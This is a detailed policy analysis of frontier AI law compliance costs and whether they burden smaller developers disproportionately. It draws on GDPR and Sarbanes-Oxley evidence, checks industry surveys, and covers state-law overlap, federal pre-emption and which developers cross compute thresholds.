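A compliance cost that is negligible for Anthropic could be a serious expense for a developer with a hundredth of its budget. How serious depends on how much of the cost is lower for smaller companies. A safety framework takes about as long to write at a small developer as at a large one, but a company with few users probably has fewer incidents to investigate.

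### Costs per firm and per model

Some costs arise once per firm. A developer needs one safety framework, one whistleblower channel and perhaps one compliance officer, however many models it sells. Other costs, such as a round of evaluations or a model report, recur with each model. The rest vary with the scale of the business, such as how many incidents and users it has and how many sites it must secure.

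The table breaks down the earlier estimates for a company that starts from scratch and releases two models a year. It leaves out the costs of security and delay.

| Kind of cost | Items | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per firm | Framework and filings, audit, New York levy, incident procedure and round-the-clock cover | $0.48 million | $9.0 million |
| Per model, for two models | Documentation and evaluations | $0.34 million | $18.2 million |
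| Variable | Screening and reporting incidents | About zero | $0.2 million |

Costs per firm make up almost 60% of the low total and a third of the high one. The split between these and other costs is rough, because an auditor has more to check at a company with more models, and New York may charge larger developers a bigger levy. Adding the costs of security and delay would make the total less fixed, because a company with many data centres has more to protect and a delay costs more when a model earns more.

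A simple formula gives compliance costs as a share of a company's budget:

share = (F + M × n + V) ÷ B

F is the cost per firm, M the cost per model, n the number of models released in a year, V the variable costs and B the yearly budget.

Suppose two hypothetical developers each face costs of $1 million per firm and $0.5 million per model, plus variable costs of 0.1% of budget. The small one has a budget of $50 million and releases one model a year. It pays $1 million + $0.5 million + $0.05 million = $1.55 million, or 3.1% of its budget. The large one has a budget of $5 billion and releases four models a year. It pays $1 million + $2 million + $5 million = $8 million, or 0.16% of its budget. The small developer therefore pays about a fifth as much as the large one, but that amount is a share of its budget about 19 times larger.

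The effect on profit can be even larger. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) compares an imaginary start-up with $2 million in revenue and a company ten times larger. Both pay $200,000 in fixed compliance costs, plus 5% of revenue. When the fixed cost triples, the start-up's operating margin falls from 13% to –7%, while the larger company's falls from 22% to 20%. Wu and Liu ran an autonomous driving start-up and had an interest in the result, but the arithmetic holds for any fixed cost. Evidence is still needed on whether frontier obligations cost the same for firms of every size.

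### The Future Society's figures

The Future Society estimated compliance costs for models of different sizes, which makes its figures an obvious place to test the claim.

| | Model at 10^24 FLOP | Model at 10^26 FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | 1.0 |
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 | 1.8 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 | 4.1 |
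| Total compliance cost | €0.82 million | €1.41 million | 1.7 |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million | 33 |

On these figures, compliance is close to a fixed cost, but this result follows from the memo's assumptions, not from observed costs. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations take a third longer with each tenfold increase in training compute, and that outside evaluators need three months rather than one for the largest model. It also allowed a flat €30,000 for the evaluator's fees and support staff, based on certification prices in other industries, which ranged from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. For investment, it assumed that spending on chips rises in proportion to training compute.

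The assumptions would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. If internal evaluations took twice as long with each tenfold increase, the total for the largest model would be about €2.2 million, still only 2.7 times the total for the smallest. Compliance would take the same share of both investments only if the largest model's total were about €27 million. Serious spending on security, which the memo leaves out, could raise it that far.

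The memo also compares models rather than companies. An established developer has a further advantage over a newcomer because it can reuse the quality management system, which makes up most of the flat €360,000.

### What happened after the EU's privacy law

Economists have had years to measure the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, cite surveys that put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The cost is far from fixed, since large firms spend about 41 times as much. But a large firm with more than about 41 times the revenue of a small one would still spend a smaller share of its revenue on compliance.

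Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a cloud-computing provider to compare firms in the EU with similar American firms before and after the law took effect. Two years later, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and did 15% less computing. The team calculated that firms were behaving as if data had become 22% more expensive. Because data is a small part of what most firms spend, the increase raised production costs by only 0.6% for software firms and 0.1% for manufacturers.

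The increase in data costs was smaller for firms with more employees, which fits the claim that regulation weighs more on small firms. The study measured only variable costs, so fixed costs can't explain the difference, and larger firms must also have found it cheaper to handle each unit of data. Learning the rules and setting up a system would add a one-off cost. The study also excludes multinationals, so it doesn't compare small firms with companies like Google.

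Estimates of the effect on profits vary more. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a 2022 working paper, found that profits fell by 8% on average among firms exposed to the law. Profits fell almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected. In the published version, Frey and Presidente (2024) estimated that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%, with no fall in sales. The 8% and 2.1% figures cover different groups of firms, but the change is large enough to make the earlier estimate for small companies unreliable.

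Privacy law also changed which suppliers companies used. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, on more than 27,000 popular websites. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. By the end of 2018, the overall effect had disappeared, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

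The small suppliers lost business because their customers dropped them, regardless of what the suppliers had spent on compliance. This is a different mechanism from a fixed cost. The AI Act could have a similar effect if companies that build products on AI models decide that a well-known developer is the safer choice under the law.

Data on website visits only partly fit the idea that regulation weighs more on smaller firms. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that small websites were vulnerable, but the effect on visits did not rise or fall steadily with size. The researchers could not fully separate the role of a site's resources from differences in how well they measured large and small sites.

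A fixed cost can also drive a product out of a market. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a working paper which found that the privacy law caused about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave. Studies of surviving firms miss these losses. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that the size of the European market gives AI companies a reason to comply instead of leaving, but that reason is weaker for a company with few European customers. A €1 million compliance bill would be 1% of European revenue for a company that earns €100 million there, and half for one that earns €2 million.

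*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the total costs were modest and that the robust finding is the heavier burden on small firms. Small firms do seem to have borne a heavier burden, but the size of the gap is much less certain because the profit estimates were revised and the results for websites were uneven. The finding also carries over poorly to frontier AI, because the privacy law affects more than 20 million firms, many of them tiny, while even a small frontier developer can afford a training run costing tens of millions of dollars.

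### Audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The closest precedent for Illinois's independent audits is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess the controls that keep their financial reports accurate. Larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to check that assessment.

In 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that smaller companies had paid disproportionately more for audits. The median company worth $75 million or less paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*.

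The $1.14 behind this ninefold gap shows how expensive any audit is for a small company, not what the outside check of controls added. Regulators kept postponing that check for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Companies worth $75 million to $250 million are a fairer comparison, because many of them did need the check. They paid 56 cents per $100, according to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, or about four times the rate of the largest companies.

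GAO later measured the requirement's cost more directly in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), which followed 98 companies that outgrew the exemption between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. The median increase was $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared early, and $47,000 the year after. The sample was random but too small to represent all public companies.

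Companies' internal costs rose with size, but slowly. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, in which companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year on complying with the act. Those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Spending $1 million would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in revenue, while spending $1.8 million would take less than 0.02% at one with $10 billion.

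Illinois's audits could show the same pattern. At the high estimate of $6.2 million, an audit would cost 1.2% of revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold, but 0.02% for one with $33 billion. The percentage increases in public companies' audit fees are a weaker guide to what AI developers would pay, because those companies were adding work to a financial audit they already bought, whereas most AI developers have no yearly safety audit to extend.

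The history of Sarbanes-Oxley also suggests that compliance costs can fall or rise after the first year. GAO cites a study covering 2004 to 2007 in which audit fees rose by more than 50% when companies first had to comply. Regulators cut the required procedures in 2007, and GAO's more recent sample shows a much smaller increase. But a member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and blamed demands from the auditors' regulator. The regulator replied that its standard had not changed since 2007.

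### Compliance staff across the US economy

The broadest evidence casts some doubt on the claim that smaller firms always pay more. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of their wage bill that American firms spend following government rules. It rates 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combines the ratings with government data on jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. By the paper's most cautious measure, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

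The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. In the published version, Trebbi and Zhang estimate that the share was 47% higher for firms with around 500 employees than for the smallest firms, and 18% higher than for the largest. The pattern also appeared in 14 million job advertisements, where mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

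Trebbi and colleagues found support for two explanations. Many rules exempt small firms, so costs rise as a company outgrows the exemptions. Large firms can save money by giving compliance work to specialists. They found no sign that tougher enforcement against firms of a particular size played a role.

The 18% gap is much smaller than fixed costs alone would produce. If compliance costs were completely fixed, a firm with 4,000 employees would spend a share of its wage bill about 88% smaller than a firm with 500, because it has eight times the staff. The actual share for the largest firms is only about 15% smaller. Most compliance work in the American economy therefore grows almost in proportion to firm size.

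The costs of frontier obligations are probably more fixed than that. Much ordinary regulation, such as rules on pay or workplace safety, applies to each worker or workplace, while frontier laws apply to models and to the company as a whole. The researchers also left out the one-off cost of learning new rules and setting up systems, which is mostly fixed and matters a good deal when the laws are new. And wages are a poor measure of size for AI developers, which spend much of their money on chips.

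Mid-sized firms may still bear the heaviest burden under frontier AI laws, because these laws also shield small developers through thresholds and exemptions. The hardest-hit company could be one that has just become large enough for the full duties but has only one or two models to spread the cost over.

### Do larger developers face more work?

Large developers release more models, and regulators may examine them more closely. In the invented example, the large developer would have to release about 298 models a year, instead of four, to spend the same share of its budget on compliance as the small one. If it released 20 models and each cost ten times as much to evaluate and document, it would spend $106 million, or 2.1% of its budget. That is much closer to the small developer's 3.1%, but it requires an extreme assumption.

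Even when costs grow with a company, they may grow more slowly than the company does. In Protiviti's survey, companies with one location spent about $700,000 a year on complying with Sarbanes-Oxley, and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million. The second group had at least ten times as many locations but spent little more than twice as much, although companies with more locations differ in other ways too.

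Smaller developers can save money by reusing work that others have paid for. The EU provides a template for summarising training data, and California and New York make large developers publish their frameworks, which a newcomer can study before writing its own. This helps because small companies often don't know where to start. A review of research on the EU's privacy law, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), describes interviews with 15 British technology start-ups that often misdirected their efforts to comply and needed more guidance from the authorities.

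Developers could share evaluations as well. If a set of tests for dangerous biological knowledge cost $1 million to design, ten developers could split the cost and pay $100,000 each. Each would still have to run the tests on its own model and interpret the results. Wu and Liu suggest a commercial version, in which specialist firms handle compliance for many start-ups and spread the fixed cost among them. A firm that did this for frontier developers would have few customers, and a developer might hesitate to show an unreleased model to a company that also works for its competitors.

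### Can AI do the compliance work?

AI tools could reduce the costs that weigh most on small developers. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, argues that automation will push the cost of complying with regulation close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect a smaller effect. They say they generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that future systems will do much of the compliance work done on a computer, including running safety tests, looking for flaws in other models, drafting reports, following changes in the law and writing to regulators.

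Other work is harder to automate. An AI agent cannot guard a data centre or shorten a waiting period set by law, and some tests need human participants. Documents and filings make up at most $2.5 million of the $9.3 million high estimate for a developer with an established safety team, so halving their cost would save about 13% of the total. Automated audits would save more if regulators accepted them.

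Current evidence suggests slow progress in cutting compliance costs through automation. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) describes existing methods as highly manual and argues that they will become unsustainable as AI systems grow more complex. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* accepts that compliance costs remain a concern for now. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies invested heavily in automation, yet their internal compliance costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, according to Protiviti. New software also adds work at first, because auditors have to test it. But the Protiviti data end before AI agents could do long office tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much agents will save.

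O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some laws should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. In their example, a law restricts the export of models that could help an untrained person make a pathogen. Today, a company would need human experts to find out whether the law covers its model. The law would take effect only once an automated test could determine this for $10,000 or less, with error rates of no more than 1%, and all companies could buy the test on fair terms. This would limit the cost for every developer, whereas a compute threshold is only meant to limit who pays it.

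O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that under the proposal, dangerous models could arrive before the automated test does, leaving the public unprotected until then. Regulators would also struggle to measure how much a tool really saves, and a few dominant suppliers could keep prices high.

Automation could narrow the gap between large and small developers if both have good tools, but widen it if only large developers do. Suppose the tools cut the costs per firm and per model by 80% for both companies in the invented example. The small developer's bill would fall from 3.1% of its budget to 0.7%, and the large one's from 0.16% to 0.11%, so the gap would shrink from about 19 times to about six. If only the large developer had tools good enough to rely on, the gap would grow to about 28 times.

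## What do companies and start-ups say the laws cost them?

Investors, founders and trade groups have argued since 2024 that frontier AI laws burden small companies most, but they rarely quantify the burden. The most specific figure, from a trade group's survey of small European tech companies, is an average loss of €94,000 to €322,000 a year per firm. Few of those companies could afford to train a frontier model. The trade group calculated the losses itself instead of having companies report them, and its formula contains serious errors.

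### Investors and founders on SB 1047

Venture investors led much of the opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, told the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while start-ups would have to pay for outside counsel. The firm also objected that developers would have to hire auditors when the industry had no standard way to measure AI safety. It did not estimate either cost.

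The point about lawyers is sound for any small developer that a law covers, and the point about auditors still applies to Illinois. But SB 1047 probably would not have covered many start-ups, because it applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage start-ups routinely exceeded $100 million, and cited companies that had raised more than that from investors. The threshold counted only the cost of training a single model, though, and a company's funding also pays for staff, experiments and other models.

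NVCA, the American venture capital industry's trade group, warned of an "outsized impact" on small teams in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). It also counted more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups that had raised $159 billion since 2020. That is about $38 million each, so the average start-up could not have trained a $100 million model even with all its funding. The bill could well have applied to the few that had raised far more.

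Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold, and expected the number to triple within a year. But it wrongly used the threshold for fine-tuning (further training) a model that the bill already covered, which was 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold for training a new model was 10^26, and no publicly released model had reached it, according to Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Training compute was growing quickly, as the firm said, so more models would have passed 10^26 before long, but the separate $100 million minimum would still have excluded the cheaper ones.

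The start-up incubator Y Combinator organised another letter, signed by more than 140 tech companies in fields from healthcare to finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Most of them probably built on other companies' models and would have had no compliance work to do, but they could still have faced indirect costs. The signatories warned that the bill's "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, could in effect ban open-source AI. Start-ups that rely on free models would then have to buy access. Wiener replied that the requirement covered only models still under the developer's control.

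Wiener argued that the largest developers had already promised to test their models but, like the investors, he gave no figure for how much the bill would add to their costs. He also had an interest in passing the bill.

Opponents also presented the bill as a way for the largest AI companies to shut out competitors. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* points out that no Big Tech company publicly supported it, IBM opposed it outright, and Google opposed it unless amended. This is good evidence that the companies didn't want the bill as protection from competitors, but they might still have benefited from it, because a company can object to a $1 million expense that would hurt a smaller rival more.

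### The campaign against the RAISE Act

American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* made a similar case against New York's RAISE Act and urged readers to ask the governor to veto it. Transformer found that the network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the act and other New York bills.

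The American Innovators Network argued that "every startup will eventually be covered", because the bill's $100 million threshold counted training and research costs over a company's whole life. But a start-up that spends $5 million a year on these would need 20 years to reach the threshold. The network also objected that the bill covered distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's output, if they cost as little as $5 million.

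The 2026 amendments, which adopted California's revenue threshold, addressed most of these concerns. The frontier model definition that Gluck sets out also has no separate rule for distilled models.

The American Innovators Network also claimed that the bill would crush start-ups and that it duplicated safeguards many developers already had. Both claims could be true if large companies have the safeguards and small ones do not, but the network gave no evidence of which companies had them.

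Transformer reports that labour groups and some start-ups and investors supported the act. Like Y Combinator's signatures, this support is weak evidence of what a frontier developer would pay, because a start-up that builds on other companies' models pays nothing to comply and may get safer models to build on.

### High-risk rules and frontier duties in Europe

European start-ups mostly complain about the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck Software, who puts the cost at under €50,000 for a five-person company that uses OpenAI's or Mistral's models. If the company fine-tunes a model on customer data to sell a hiring tool, Hogue-Spears expects costs of €200,000 to €500,000 upfront and €80,000 to €150,000 a year. These are predictions about high-risk duties that had not yet taken effect.

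The co-founder of Multiply, which makes marketing tools, tells TechRound that the Act will disproportionately burden smaller AI companies, but adds that Multiply doesn't train frontier models. Another founder says most start-ups using other companies' models are worrying about the wrong thing, because their main task is to check their suppliers.

The German AI Association and other groups ran an earlier survey of European start-ups, ActuIA reports. More than 100 start-ups and 15 venture capital firms took part. According to Whittaker's *EU AI Act*, the results suggested that at least 33% of AI systems would count as high-risk, compared with the European Commission's assumption of 5–15%. If the start-ups were right, the official cost totals for high-risk rules would at least double. But they were classifying their own products under an unfinished law, and the result does not apply to duties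 for frontier models.

The German AI Association later welcomed the Digital Omnibus for reducing "disproportionate regulatory burdens" on start-ups and other smaller companies. As evidence of the burden, it cited the Commission's projection of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029. The Commission estimated that the AI Act changes would save at most €433.2 million a year. At that rate, reaching €5 billion would take more than 11 years, so most of the projected savings must come from changes to other digital rules.

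### The survey behind the €94,000 to €322,000

TechRound attributes the losses to legal uncertainty and dates the survey to February 2026, but the polling firm TechnoMetrica ran it from 26 August to 7 September 2025 for ACT | The App Association, a trade group. The results came out on 9 October, according to *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025).

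The App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) covers 557 technology companies with up to 250 employees and less than $35 million in revenue. The median company had 55 employees and revenue of $2.15 million. About half the companies developed AI, and the median developer spent $46,070 on it for the year. Of the developers, 69% relied on OpenAI's models and only 15% used custom models or their own.

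The 58% figure combines developers who said that regulations had delayed their products "significantly" (14%) or "somewhat" (45%). The two shares add up to 59% because of rounding. The App Association did not publish the exact wording of the question or ask about each law separately. In its report, it blames the AI Act, the EU's privacy law, the Digital Markets Act (which regulates large online platforms) and two British laws together.

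When the survey began, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only 24 days, and its high-risk rules did not yet apply. These rules can't explain many of the delays that companies had already experienced, although some companies may have been preparing early. More than a fifth of the companies were from the UK, which is outside the EU. In the United States, which had no comparable federal law, 44% of developers also reported delays from regulation. That is about 14 percentage points lower than the share in the European group, and the difference may reflect European law or other differences between the two groups.

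According to a footnote in its report, The App Association calculated lost revenue by multiplying median revenue by the 29% of firms that had lost clients, and assuming that each had lost 5–10% of its revenue. But the report describes the 29% as a share of the firms that had faced delays, which were only 60% of the total.

The second part covers savings that firms missed because they got new AI models late. The App Association multiplied a typical firm's yearly operating costs of $1.75 million by four percentages: the 85% of firms that save money with AI, the 60% that face delays, an assumed 50% of savings that depend on delayed models, and an assumed 70% that firms cannot recover in other ways. It left out how much AI saves, which was a median of 8.9% of costs in the survey. In effect, it assumed that AI saves each of these firms its entire operating costs.

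| Part of the loss, per firm per year | As published | With the missing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $31,000–62,000 | × 60% = $19,000–37,000 |
| Missed savings, for delays of 3 to 12 months | $78,000–313,000 | × 8.9% = $7,000–28,000 |
| Total | $109,000–375,000 (€94,000–322,000) | $26,000–65,000 |

The corrected range still depends on guesses about lost revenue and the length of delays. Most of the published loss comes from waiting for other companies' models rather than from compliance. If frontier obligations make OpenAI or Google launch later in Europe, small customers could bear a cost that estimates of the developers' own spending would leave out. But a developer may also launch late because of privacy or competition law, or for commercial reasons, and the survey can't separate these causes.

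The companies themselves expected lower compliance costs. The largest group, 43%, expected to spend $5,000 to $25,000 a year, and another 16% expected to spend less. About 82% were confident that they could comply, and 61% thought regulation would speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust.

The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs* includes none of these results among its key takeaways. The press release instead says that 76% of respondents found regulation affected adoption "at least moderately". That figure includes the 24% who reported only a slight effect, so the correct number is 52%.

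The App Association confirmed to Bloomberg that it gets more than half its funding from Apple, according to MacTech's *App Association gets most of its funding from Apple* (2022), but it denies being beholden to the company. Apple has an interest in weaker platform rules, and one member quoted in the report complains that Apple's features arrive late in Europe.

### Do American companies bear most of the EU's burden?

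*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that the burden falls disproportionately on American companies. Nagrath wrote it for ITIF, the pro-industry think tank behind the €31 billion estimate. Of the 12 developers that had probably trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, seven were American and one was European. American companies also supply many of Europe's high-risk systems.

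American companies will probably pay the largest total, but they also have the most customers. Nagrath reports that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. If all 12 developers paid the same amount to comply with the systemic-risk rules, the seven American ones would pay 58% of the total, a light burden relative to their share of traffic. Traffic is only a rough substitute for revenue, but Nagrath gives no compliance costs that would allow a better comparison.

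Nagrath also argues that Chinese developers face no comparable burden because they have few European customers. But a Chinese company avoids these duties only if it stays out of the EU market. If it offers a model there, it has the same duties as an American company and would have less European revenue to cover any fixed costs.

Much of Nagrath's argument is about fines, which can reach 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses of AI and 3% for breaches of the duties on models. For Microsoft, with revenue of $281.7 billion, those limits would be $19.7 billion and $8.5 billion. Fines are not a compliance cost, though Nagrath has a fair point that basing them on worldwide turnover exposes companies to large fines even if they earn most of their money outside AI.

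### What do differing state laws add?

NVCA and the American Innovators Network both warned that a patchwork of state laws would make compliance harder. But California's and New York's laws overlap in their safety frameworks, and Gluck found that they also define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents identically and require almost the same contents in transparency reports.

The next table gives a rough estimate for a large developer that releases two models a year. It uses 500 hours for the first safety framework, the midpoint of the earlier estimate of 400–600 hours. The other hour figures are assumptions.

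| Task | California | New York alone | New York, after California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 500 | 500 | 25 |
| Transparency reports | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Quarterly risk summaries | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Incident procedure | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Whistleblower channel | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ownership disclosure | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total hours | 880 | 860 | 103 |

On these assumptions, the developer can reuse 88% of the work, and complying with New York's law adds $10,300 to $51,500 at $100 to $500 an hour. Even if the developer had to redo half of the work, the added cost would be $43,000 to $215,000. New York's levy, estimated earlier at $200,000 to $400,000 a year, would probably cost more than the duplicated paperwork.

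Incident reporting is the hardest compliance work to reuse from one state to the other. New York's 72-hour deadline can start when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and the report goes to a different agency. But because both states require a report within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, a developer needs someone on call at weekends under either law. New York's shorter deadline therefore adds less work than it first appears to.

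Complying with different state laws becomes expensive when states add new duties or fees. If ten more states copied New York's law, the extra paperwork would cost about $0.1 million to $0.5 million a year, but ten similar levies would cost $2 million to $4 million. Illinois's audit alone could cost $0.24 million to $6.2 million. The laws may also become more different over time, because New York's regulator can write new rules, while only the legislature can change California's definitions.

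### The argument for a single federal rule

Companies that want one national standard usually ask Congress for pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the block would apply to laws on AI development.

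The draft federal bill might not save frontier developers money. It would require two audits a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Two audits at the estimated Illinois price would cost $0.5 million to $12.4 million, although the second should be cheaper than the first. Removing New York's extra paperwork, its levy and the Illinois audit would save about $0.5 million to $6.7 million. A federal rule would clearly be cheaper only if its duties were no heavier than the state duties it replaced.

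Supporters of pre-emption also want certainty. Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that a state law that applies to developers outside the state unlawfully interferes with interstate commerce, and a single rule would avoid years of litigation over that question. It would also spare developers from tracking bills in 50 legislatures. But a three-year block is short for a company planning its models and staff, and the states could regulate again when it ended.

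Opponents object mainly to losing protections. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats criticised the June draft, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal pre-emption attempt since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The sponsors of the RAISE Act agreed that a federal standard would be better but did not want to wait for Congress to pass one.

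McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found more lawmakers willing to regulate AI development but did not expect quick action. According to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Democratic control of both chambers from January 2027 could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect the same month. By the time Congress could replace them, developers will already have paid most of the set-up costs, so pre-emption would save them only the yearly costs.

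## Which smaller developers do the laws reach, and what relief do they get?

Small AI companies have different duties, though trade groups often talk as if they all had the same ones. A start-up that sells a chatbot built on OpenAI's model has no frontier obligations, while a company that spends $25 million training its own model would probably have to meet the EU's strictest ones. Smaller developers fall into four groups.

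| Group | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Builds on another company's model | No model duties | None |
| Trains a model below the thresholds | Documentation, information for customers, copyright policy, training summary | None |
| Modifies a large model | Model duties only if the change is big enough | None, unless the company itself uses more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Trains above a threshold but is far smaller than the leaders | All model duties, including those for systemic risk | Short transparency report and incident reports; whistleblower protection in California |

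**Companies that build on other companies' models** gain rights under the AI Act. Suppliers must give them documentation about the model, according to the copy of the current law in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The European Commission says these companies can report suppliers that break the rules to the AI Office through a dedicated channel. Their products may still fall under the high-risk rules, but those are not frontier obligations.

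**Companies that train smaller models** have duties only in Europe. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough lower limit for a general-purpose model. At the earlier price of $22 million for 10^25 FLOP, a training run at that limit costs about $220,000, which many start-ups can afford. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models likely to be above the limit, although not all of them are on the European market. The low estimate for documenting a model, $10,000, would be almost 5% of the cost of a run at the limit.

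**Companies that modify a large model** rarely take on its developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the developer of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters from earlier needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Training it further on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP and cost around $5,000. The company would need 5,000 times as much compute to reach a third of the original.

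California's definition is narrower still. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on the model, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York uses the same wording.

### How many developers are above the thresholds?

The best public count of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP comes from Epoch AI, which identified 33 as of mid-2025. The 12 developers that Nagrath cites come from Epoch's list. Seven are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai), one is Saudi (Aramco) and one is European (Mistral).

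Most of the 12 are very large companies or have raised many billions of dollars. The clearest exceptions are Inflection, Mistral and Z.ai, with two models each.

| Developer | Models | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 each |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus | 1.2 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 |

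Several of these models are close enough to the threshold that a small error would move them across it. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 for Inflection-2, and the law applies only above that. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also found 22 more models that it thought were below 10^25 but could not rule out being above it. The list is now about 18 months old, so the current number is almost certainly higher.

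Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). Other models may also have exceeded 10^26. Eight have no numerical estimate, and the list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, although the middle of Epoch AI's cost range for that model implies more than 10^26.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. If developers average as many models each as they did at the 10^25 threshold (33 models from 12 developers), about 11 developers would have a model above 10^26, with a range of four to 29. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because the projection assumed that investment in the largest training run would triple every year, while the cost of the largest run seems to have roughly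 doubled each year.

### Which relief applies to frontier obligations?

Most of the relief that European legislators created for small companies does not apply to model developers.

| Relief | Who gets it | Does it reduce frontier obligations? |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million revenue test | Smaller frontier developers in California and New York | Yes, it removes most of them |
| University exemption | Accredited colleges doing AI research in New York | Yes |
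| Simplified compliance under the Code of Practice | SMEs and small mid-caps in the EU | Yes, but mainly reporting |
| Open-source exemption | Developers of openly released models in the EU | Only below the systemic-risk tier |
| Lower caps on fines | SMEs and small mid-caps in the EU | No |
| Simpler quality management and documentation forms | SMEs, and small mid-caps for some measures | No, high-risk systems only |
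| Priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision | SMEs and small mid-caps in the EU | No, AI systems only |

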